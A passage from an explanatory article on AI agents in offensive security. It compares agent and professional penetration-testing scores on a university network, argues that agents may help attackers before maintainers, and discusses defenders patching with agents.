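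Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, with eight points for a critical flaw and one for an informative finding.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
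| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models outscored nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, and that excludes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout. The paper's abstract reports this result alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of the version with GPT-5, which outscored only half of the professionals.

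GPT-5 solved about the same share of Cybench challenges in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold (45.9%). On the live network, however, its score was nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. CyAgent ended its run in just under two hours, and Codex in under 20 minutes. Short puzzles can't test whether an agent will stop too soon when it has thousands of machines to examine.

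The agents and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS had trouble with the visual interface and reported only minor problems there. The professionals gave up on an old server whose page would not load in modern browsers, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It therefore struggled mainly to notice where to look, as did the agents in BountyBench.

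The test was unusually realistic because the network was not built as a practice target. But the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals also had at most ten hours for a job that usually takes one or two weeks, and the sample was too small for firm conclusions about people and agents in general.

### One success or every change

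A score of 10% looks poor and a score of 90% looks good, but this depends on the job. Suppose an attacker's agent breaks into 10% of the companies it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets into at least one of 20 companies is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Suppose a maintainer's agent gets 90% of its changes right. The chance that at least one of 20 changes is faulty is also 88%. The attacker can ignore the failures and use one success, but the maintainer has to find any faulty changes or leave them in the software. This is why software teams need reviewers, and why, as scores rise, agents can become useful to attackers before they become useful to maintainers.

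The calculation favours attackers who don't care which company they breach. An attacker who wants one particular company's data has only one target, and if that company's network is closely monitored, a single failure can end the attack. Many faulty software changes are also harmless or easy to undo.

Agents have also breached real systems, in 2025 and 2026. These incidents show that agents can succeed against organisations that never agreed to a test. They are weak evidence of how often agents succeed, because failed attempts mostly go unreported. It is also often unclear how much a person contributed. The ARTEMIS paper noted in 2025 that attackers were already using AI successfully, although leading models scored around 50% or less on several security tests. It took this as a sign that the tests leave out important parts of real attacks. Another possible explanation is that an attacker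 with many potential targets can do well even with a low success rate.

### Defenders with the same agents

Defenders can use the same agents, and they have some advantages. A company can search its own source code for flaws before it releases a program, while an outsider often has to work without the code. The company can also fail as often as it likes without alerting anyone. Once it repairs a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw.

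Companies that own their code can also repair it quickly. According to Anthropic, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of its Claude Security product, compared with 97 known repairs in open-source projects at about the same time. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a careful process of private disclosure. Anthropic sells the product, and its figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were or whether the repairs held. Still, the figure suggests that the delay in repairs depends more on how people organise the work than on what agents can do.

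A repair protects nobody until users install it, and this step can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Stenberg describes a call with a large American power company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines and wanted help updating it. He couldn't help because another application had installed the file, and only that application's makers could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which application it was. The flaws in the old copy were public. Sperisen and colleagues expect that unskilled people with agents will soon be able to exploit many such unpatched systems, if they can't already.
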